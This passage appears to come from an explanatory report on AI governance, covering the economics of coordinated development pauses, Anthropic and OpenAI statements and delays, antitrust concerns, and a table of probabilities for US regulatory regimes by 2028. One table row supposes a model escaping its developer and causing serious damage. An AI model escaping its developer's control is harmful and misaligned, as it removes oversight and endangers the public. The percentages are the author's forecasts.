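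The cost of a pause also depends on whether competitors pause. Suppose a pause would save a developer 20 in expected losses from accidents. If it pauses alone, it loses 30 in sales to its rivals, but if they all pause, it loses 10. Each developer will then pause only if it expects the others to. In August, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later discussed coordinating a pause with rivals.

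Such an agreement may be illegal. TechSpot reports that Amodei's call for a slowdown, which Altman supported, has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Amodei accepts that some useful coordination will need government support. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the deeper criticism that Anthropic, by trying to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, also drives them to build more powerful models faster.

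OpenAI has also given up some sales for safety. In September it delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers were worried, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. So far, OpenAI's pauses have lasted days or weeks and have followed accidents that brought it public criticism. A pause long enough to lose its lead would be a much harder test of its commitment to safety, and no American law could currently require such a pause.

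### How likely each regime is

Each percentage below is the chance that the regime will be the strictest one US law applies to the largest developers at the end of 2028. The percentages add up to 100.

| Regime | Chance | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted private market | 3% | Chinese chips that match Nvidia's, which would make export controls pointless |
| Private ownership with export licences | 70% | A long period without serious accidents, or a White House that blocks limits on use |
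| Licensed large-scale use | 20% | An escaped model that does serious damage outside its developer, or compute audits that several companies adopt voluntarily |
| Capped total with tradable permits | 4% | An agreement between the United States and China to count and inspect each other's chips |
| State or international pool | 3% | A war or an AI-enabled attack that leads the government to take over data centres |

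A cap is less likely than a licence because it needs a system for counting compute and the cooperation of other countries to prevent developers from moving abroad. Licences could start with the few companies that already report large training runs. The chance of a licence would rise to perhaps one in three if Congress passed a law requiring independent evaluators inside the leading developers, since a regulator would then have people who could check whether a company was meeting the licence's conditions.
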